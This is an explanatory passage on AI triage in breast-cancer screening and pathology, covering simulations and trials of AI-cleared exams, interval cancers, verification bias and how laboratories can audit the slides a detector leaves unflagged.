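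Screening misses more cancers when AI clears more exams without a radiologist reading them. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian simulation by Moshina and colleagues on 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms, in which radiologists would read only the exams that the AI scored as high-risk. This approach would cut human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had detected.

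### Letting the AI decide only when it is confident

A low score can mean that the breast looks normal to the AI or that the AI can't interpret the image. A Dutch group led by Sarah Verboom tried to separate the two, as described in RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025). The AI estimates each exam's probability of cancer and, separately, how uncertain that probability is. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so the probability alone is a poor guide to when they are wrong.

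When the AI is confident, the woman gets a normal result if the probability is low and a call-back if it is high, and no radiologist looks at the exam. Two radiologists read all the other exams in the usual way.

The researchers tested this on 41,469 exams from Utrecht from 2003 to 2018, using half to set the thresholds and the other half to measure the results. The AI was confident about 38% of the exams. Per 1,000 exams, the hybrid strategy would have detected 6.6 cancers and called back 23.6 women, compared with 6.7 and 23.9 when two radiologists read every exam.

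The uncertainty estimate seems to pick out the exams on which the AI is reliable. The AI's area under the curve was 0.96 on exams where it was confident and 0.87 where it wasn't. Two women whose cancers the AI would have missed on its own had uncertain scores, so radiologists would have read their exams. One cancer that the hybrid strategy would have missed was an early, non-invasive tumour in a 52-year-old woman. The two radiologists had also disagreed about her mammogram.

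Even on the exams it was confident about, the AI's sensitivity was 85.4%, compared with 88.9% for two radiologists. The AI was also uncertain more often about younger women with dense breasts, so they would benefit least from faster reading. The 38% refers to exams, not reading time, and the exams left for radiologists are probably the harder ones, as in Germany. Verboom says further research, ideally a prospective trial, is needed to show how much reading time the strategy saves.

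The AI would also have made 19% of the call-backs without a radiologist. Verboom says most women prefer to have at least one radiologist read their mammogram, and suggests that radiologists could review the AI's call-backs as well as its uncertain cases. That would take little time, because fewer than 24 women in 1,000 are called back.

### More disagreements to settle

Many European programmes could save nearly half of their readings more simply by replacing one of the two radiologists with AI. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. They ran Google's software on the mammograms of 115,973 women from five British screening services, using records of which women developed cancer in the following 39 months.

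| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening reads by people | 249,916 | 133,943 | −46.4% |
| Arbitration reads | 7,740 | 12,408 | +60.3% |
| Total reader time, in screening reads | 288,616 | 195,983 | −32.1% |

Arbitration is the British equivalent of the consensus conference. Judging by the totals, Kelly and colleagues counted one arbitration read as five screening reads. On that basis, the additional arbitration took up a fifth of the time saved, and arbitration reads would have to quadruple to cancel the saving.

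That could happen with a badly chosen threshold. When the researchers ran the software alongside routine screening in London, without letting it affect anyone's care, it initially flagged 11.3% of exams at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The researchers had set the threshold on mammograms from about 2016, and by 2023 the machines, the readers and the mix of women had changed. After they adjusted the threshold, the AI still flagged 6.7% and 10%.

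In the simulation, the AI and one reader detected 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, and missed 40 that the two readers had detected. Nearly all the cancers in both groups were invasive or high-grade. The net gain is large, but 40 women would have been diagnosed later because a person was no longer reading their mammogram.

Reading screening mammograms is a small part of breast radiologists' work in Norway, which limits the time AI can save. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, collected staffing and reading data from all 16 of the country's breast centres, which screened 247,122 women in 2024. Reading the mammograms took 6.5 full-time years of work, about 9% of the radiologists' total. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would save about 3.3 full-time years, or 4.5% of their work.

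Even that estimate is generous, because it allows a minute per reading when the measured average was 41 seconds. Examining the women who had been called back took 6.2 full-time years, almost as long as all the screening reads. Each percentage-point rise in the call-back rate adds about 1.9 years, so a rise from the current 3.2% to only about 4.9% would cancel the saving, though in the German study the adjusted rate hardly changed. Hovda and colleagues think the main benefit of AI in Norway may be detecting more cancers.

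### Flags that the panel dismissed

The extra cancers in such simulations would be found in practice only if radiologists acted on the AI's flags. ScreenTrustCAD, a trial of almost 55,000 women in Sweden, shows how often they do. Two radiologists and Lunit's AI each read every exam independently, and any exam that one of them flagged went to a consensus discussion. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, compares what happened to the flagged exams.

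| Who flagged the exam | Exams | Called back | Cancer among those called back |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 4.6% | 22% |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 38.6% | 25% |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 629 | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| All three | 484 | 82.6% | 34.2% |

The panel called back three times as many women when only one radiologist had flagged them as when only the AI had, although the AI's flags were far more likely to lead to a cancer diagnosis. If the panel had treated both kinds of flag alike, it would have called back about 180 more women flagged only by the AI. Even if only 3.4% of them had cancer, the yield for a lone radiologist's flags, the panel would have found six more cancers.

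This doesn't prove that the panel dismissed real cancers. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the researchers cautioned that the signs on these mammograms may have been less obvious to a radiologist. The panel probably called back the most convincing cases, so the 22% can't be applied to the 1,800 it dismissed. The researchers planned to check later how many of those women developed cancer. In Germany, radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, and nobody yet knows how many were correct.

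Other data make it likely that some were. In the British simulation, the AI flagged 25% of the women whose cancer was found between a normal screening result and the next round. It marked the exact lesion in 58% of those flagged cases. In the rest, an arbitration panel would have seen a mark in the wrong place, or on the wrong breast, and could reasonably have dismissed it.

The table also shows that the panel called back 623 women whom the AI had not flagged, nearly half of all call-backs, and found 18 of the 235 cancers among them. If a programme called back only women whom the AI had flagged, it would spare about 600 healthy women a call-back but would miss 18 cancers or diagnose them later.

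### Cancers that surface between screening rounds

Detection rates don't include cancers that both the radiologists and the AI missed. Many of these later appear as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round is due. Interval cancers are especially important when radiologists read some exams less thoroughly, because they may be the only evidence of a cancer missed on those exams. They also help show whether detecting more cancers is useful. If the additional cancers would soon have caused symptoms, the number of interval cancers should fall.

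The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI scored each exam from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes how one radiologist read exams scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. Radiologists could also see the AI's marks. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives the trial's earlier results, in which screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and radiologists did 44.2% less reading with AI. That reduction implies that nearly nine in ten exams were read by just one radiologist.

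*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the trial's follow-up results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the result as a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

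So the trial gives good evidence that halving the reading of most exams did not greatly increase the number of missed cancers, and weaker evidence that AI reduced it. The AI group had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) and fewer that were larger than 2 cm or otherwise advanced (38 against 48), but the researchers presented these comparisons as descriptive only.

Counting interval cancers as misses, recall rose from 73.8% without AI (262 of 355 cancers) to 80.5% with it (338 of 420). Most of the rise comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening, since interval cancers fell by only 11. If interval cancers had not fallen, recall would still have reached 78.4%.

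The next screening round would probably have found some of the 76 anyway, and an earlier diagnosis may help those women. Others may be cancers that would never have caused harm. This is a particular concern in Germany, where 0.6 of the 1.0 extra cancers per 1,000 women were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that does not always progress. In MASAI, recall rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which is more encouraging. Only the next rounds of screening can show how many of the extra cancers were early diagnoses.

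A larger trial could settle whether interval cancers fall. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported in November that nearly 700,000 women would take part over three years. If half of them have AI-supported screening and interval cancers occur at the rate in Kelly and colleagues' data, each group would have about 1,000 of these cancers. The uncertainty in the ratio between the groups' rates would then shrink to about 9% either way, enough to distinguish a 12% fall from no change. England screens women every three years, so the full count won't be available until about three years after the last woman's mammogram.

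## How to find out what was missed outside the flags

A breast-screening programme learns of some of its missed cancers within a few years, when they are diagnosed as interval cancers. A laboratory that reads only flagged material needs to find its missed findings sooner, and it can't identify them from its own records.

Suppose a detector goes through 10,000 slides and flags something on 1,000. Readers examine those 1,000 in full, confirm findings on 450 and dismiss the other 550. Nobody looks at the remaining 9,000. The laboratory can calculate that 55% of the flagged slides were false alarms, but it can't calculate the detector's sensitivity. Every recorded finding is on a slide the detector flagged, so the records alone would always give a sensitivity of 100%.

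Partial verification bias arises when most of the people who get the definitive test were positive on the first test. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a made-up example of 500 people who have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy and five of those have cancer. Among people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But only one in ten people with a normal scan had a biopsy, so the five cancers scale up to 50. Scaling up the 50 cancers found after an abnormal scan in the same way gives 67. The corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

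The corrected sensitivity depends on a few cases. If there had been two cancers among the 40 instead of five, it would be 77%. With one it would be 87%, and with none 100%. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of HPV tests on self-collected swabs that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, which a single missed case would have reduced to 70%.

### Re-reading a sample of the unflagged slides

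The most direct check is to draw a random sample of the unflagged slides and read them in full. Suppose the laboratory re-reads 1,000 of the 9,000 and finds two positive slides that the detector missed. Each sampled slide represents nine unflagged slides, so the estimate is 18 misses and a recall of 450 out of 468, or 96%. The 95% confidence interval is very wide because the estimate rests on only two misses.

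| Slides re-read | Misses found | Estimated misses among 9,000 | 95% interval | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | up to 27 | 94% or more |
| 1,000 | 2 | 18 | 2 to 65 | 87% to over 99% |
| 3,000 | 6 | 18 | 7 to 39 | 92% to 99% |

At three minutes a slide, the smaller sample takes 50 hours and the larger one 150. Reading all 9,000 would take 450.

The top row applies the 3/n limit used earlier for tissue slides, known as the rule of three. With no misses in 1,000 slides, there could still be as many as 27 in 9,000. Webber (2012) similarly warns in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* that a small sample of the documents rejected by a search may contain nothing relevant and so suggest perfect recall.

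The same clean sample is much weaker evidence of high recall when findings are rare. If readers had confirmed 45 findings instead of 450, 27 misses would put recall at 63%. To show that recall was at least 95%, the laboratory would have to re-read nearly two-thirds of the unflagged slides and find nothing.

These figures also assume that readers recognised every finding on the flagged slides. In MAVARIC, about three-quarters of the investigated misses were inside the fields the screener had looked at. So the laboratory should also re-read some of the 550 dismissed slides. If one in 20 had a finding, that would be about 27 misses, more than the estimate for all 9,000 unflagged slides. Webber notes that the two groups can be sampled at different rates, as long as each miss counts for the number of slides it represents.

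The laboratory can also sample more heavily from the unflagged slides with the highest scores, where most misses probably are. This makes the estimate more precise if it still samples some low-scoring slides. Otherwise, it would never find the misses on those slides.

### The auditor also misses findings

An audit counts only the misses the auditor recognises. In *AI for pathologists* (2026), Vazzano, Challa and colleagues had five pathologists and a trainee read 172 lymph-node slides. On average, the readers detected 88.7% of the slides with tumour using the ordinary stain and 95.4% using an antibody stain. Very small deposits are much harder to detect. In *Evaluating the Performance of LYDIA* (Kalykakis, Tarampoulous and colleagues, 2026), four experienced pathologists working without AI detected 40% of the slides that held only isolated tumour cells.

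Findings that a detector misses tend to be hard for people to spot as well. If auditors recognise only half of them, the estimate of 18 misses should be 36, and recall is 93% rather than 96%. An antibody stain on the sampled slides would reduce the problem. It also helps if the auditors, like the second readers in the Manchester trial, can't tell these slides from routine ones. Otherwise they might search harder than usual, or less hard if they know that the detector found nothing.

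### Planted cases and later diagnoses

A laboratory can also mix slides with known findings into the daily work, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. This is efficient because every planted slide tests the detector, while 1,000 random unflagged slides in the example held two findings. If the detector flags 96 of 100 planted slides, its sensitivity is probably between 90% and 99%. But someone had to detect those findings first, so the set leaves out the kind that everybody overlooks. Slides that a reader called normal, from patients later found to have disease, would make a harder and more useful set.

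American cervical screening laboratories must already trace later diagnoses back to the original image. Under the online US Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), a laboratory that finds high-grade changes or cancer in a woman must review all the normal slides it received from her in the previous five years. This review shows whether abnormal cells were on the earlier slides, but it can't give a miss rate because some women never return and some lesions disappear untreated. The results may also arrive after the laboratory has replaced the software.

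The same rules require an audit of at least 10% of the cases that screeners called negative, before the results go out. The sample must include randomly chosen cases and cases from women at higher risk. Each screener's audit results help determine their daily slide limit. Some laboratories also re-read negative slides from women with a positive HPV test, according to PathologyOutlines. Targeted checks find more misses for the same effort, but only the random part of the sample can be used to estimate how many were missed across all the slides.

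### The audit at Magee-Womens Hospital

Chivukula, Saad and colleagues (2007), in *Introduction of the Thin Prep Imaging System™ (TIS)*, describe an audit of flagged-only reading at a hospital in Pittsburgh. During the laboratory's first year with the ThinPrep imager, 17 screeners each re-read by hand 200 slides that had been negative with the imager. They found four misses among the 3,400 slides, all low-grade, which is a rate of 0.12% (the paper misprints it as 0.012%). One of the four women had a biopsy, which showed CIN1, and a tissue scraping from another was negative.

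The audit by Chivukula and colleagues was too small to establish their claim that the imager missed no detectable high-grade lesions. By the rule of three, up to 0.09% of the negative slides could have been high-grade. About 88,000 of the 104,457 slides the laboratory examined that year were negative, so it could have missed as many as 78 high-grade slides while reporting 714. Its recall for high-grade slides could have been as low as 90%.

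The audit could have missed a loss of 8%, the size that MAVARIC measured. A loss of that size would have left about 62 high-grade slides among the 88,000, and two or three in the sample. Auditors who recognised every high-grade slide would still have had a 9% chance of finding none, and auditors who recognised half would have had a 30% chance. The share of slides with a high-grade result rose from 0.60% in the previous year to 0.68%, which makes a large loss less likely, though other things may have changed between the two years.

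The low-grade estimate is also uncertain because only two of the four misses were found in random checks. The other two were found because each woman had an earlier abnormal result. Compared with the 4,409 low-grade slides it reported that year, the laboratory missed roughly 100 if all four misses are a fair sample, or about 50 if only the two from random checks count.

### What the missed findings look like

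The kind of finding missed matters as much as the number. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Prostate Cancer Diagnosis for Reduced Use of Immunohistochemistry*, Blilie, Mulliqi and colleagues (2025) examined the misses of an AI that estimates the probability of cancer in each prostate biopsy slide. They tested it on 510 difficult slides from laboratories in Norway, France and Switzerland, for which a pathologist had ordered an antibody stain. At a threshold of 50%, the AI classified 22 of the 250 cancer slides as benign. Its miss rate would presumably be lower on ordinary slides.

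The researchers mixed the 22 misses with 12 others, and a pathologist re-read them without knowing which were which, then discussed the misses with a specialist. Eighteen of the misses contained at most a tiny amount of low-grade cancer. Another was probably ductal carcinoma, a less common type. The other three were high-grade cancers, in tissue with folds and crushed areas that partly hid the tumour. The two pathologists thought most of the 22 didn't meet the criteria for a definite cancer diagnosis, even with the antibody stains they had.

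Blilie and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that a pathologist would miss those three, since the invasion was easy to see. But under pre-screening, no pathologist would have opened the slides. The AI's heat maps had highlighted the suspicious areas on the missed slides, even though it classified the slides as benign overall, so a reader directed to those areas would have had a chance of detecting the cancers.

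Lowering the threshold to 1% removed all the misses at all three sites. With no misses in 250 slides, the true miss rate on similar slides could still be as high as about 1.2%.

In lymph nodes, AI detectors mostly miss the smallest deposits. Flach, Samuels and colleagues (2025), in *Head-to-Head Comparison of 2 Artificial Intelligence Tools for Detecting Lymph Node Metastases*, tested two commercial detectors on nodes from 455 patients with six types of cancer. Visiopharm's tool is meant for breast and colorectal cancer. LYDIA, from DeepPath, is approved for those two as well as lung cancer and melanoma. Neither is intended for head and neck or vulvar cancer. Both were excellent at detecting deposits wider than 2 mm in all six cancers. LYDIA was slightly better on smaller deposits, particularly in lung cancer and melanoma, which Visiopharm's tool isn't meant for.

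Both tools raised many false flags, and approval for a cancer type was a poor guide to how many to expect. Flach and colleagues single out lung cancer, which LYDIA is approved for, as a case where false flags might limit practical use.

Kalykakis and colleagues, some of whom work for DeepPath, give LYDIA's sensitivity in that comparison as 100% for deposits over 2 mm, 98.7% for micrometastases and 77.4% for isolated tumour cells (clusters no wider than 0.2 mm). Breast cancer patients whose nodes hold only isolated tumour cells generally don't need further treatment for those cells, according to Inside Precision Medicine's *AI Boosts Positive Lymph Node Detection in Breast Cancer*. Most of the deposits LYDIA missed in that comparison would therefore not change treatment.

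### Why a published sensitivity may not hold at a new site

The same software can have a different sensitivity at different hospitals because the mix of deposit sizes varies. LYDIA's figures for the three deposit sizes give an overall sensitivity of 97% at a hospital where 60% of the deposits are over 2 mm, 30% are micrometastases and 10% are isolated cells. At a hospital where the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%, overall sensitivity is 91%. Sectra's product listing, *DeepPath™–LYDIA*, advertises more than 99%, but a hospital with many tiny deposits should expect less.

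The slides also differ in tissue processing, staining and scanning. Test sets often leave out the worst slides. Vazzano and colleagues, who tried Visiopharm's tool on 12 tumour types, excluded slides with poor staining, dead tissue or artefacts. A working laboratory has to diagnose those slides too, and the three high-grade prostate misses all involved artefacts.

An AI doesn't always detect fewer cancers at a new site. The prostate AI was trained on slides prepared at the Norwegian laboratory, yet at the 50% threshold it detected 91% to 94% of the cancers at all three laboratories. False alarms varied more. At the 1% threshold, it cleared 81% of the benign slides in Norway, 71% in France and 52% in Switzerland. The Swiss laboratory would also have missed no cancers, but it would have saved only half as many stains.

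AuntMinnieEurope's *Dutch team reports success with CAD software for lung nodules* describes a Dutch hospital that checked its lung-nodule detector on 145 randomly chosen CT scans. Sensitivity was 88%, compared with the manufacturer's figure of 87%. The scans held only about 90 nodules, so the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 79% to 94%. The radiologists who decided what counted as a nodule could see the software's marks, and any nodule that both they and the software missed would not be counted.

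### When to go back to full reading

A laboratory should decide before it starts what audit result would end flagged-only reading. Suppose the laboratory in the example re-reads 1,000 unflagged slides for every 10,000 it processes, expects to find about two misses per audit, and sets the limit at five. If nothing changes, chance alone will produce five or more misses in about one audit in 19. If recall drops from 96% to 90%, the expected number rises to about five, and a single audit will reach the limit only about 60% of the time. At least one of two audits will reach it about 84% of the time.

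The laboratory then has to deal with the slides it has already reported. American rules for laboratory tests require a laboratory to evaluate all patient results since the last acceptable run when a control sample fails. Following the same approach for a detector would mean re-reading the unflagged slides since the last satisfactory audit, which in the example could be up to 9,000 slides and take up to 450 hours. Auditing three times as often, with the same number of slides each time, would cut the backlog to a third but triple the audit work.

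Changes such as a new scanner, a new stain supplier, a software update or a different group of patients should prompt a check without waiting for the next audit. The laboratory can rerun a stored set of known positive slides through the detector, which takes almost no reader time. If the detector flags every slide in a set of 300, its miss rate on such slides is probably below 1%. The slides have to go through whatever has changed, so the laboratory needs to rescan them after changing scanners, or cut and stain fresh sections after changing stains.

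The share of slides that the detector flags is also worth tracking, because collecting it takes no extra work. It revealed the badly set threshold in the London test of Google's mammography software. A steady share is weaker evidence that the detector is working well, since a change in staining could make it miss real findings while adding enough false flags to keep the share the same.

If the audit's misses are all on folded or badly stained slides, the laboratory can return to full reading for only those slides. It would then need a new random sample of the other slides, because the audit that revealed the pattern can't also confirm that flagged-only reading is safe for the rest.
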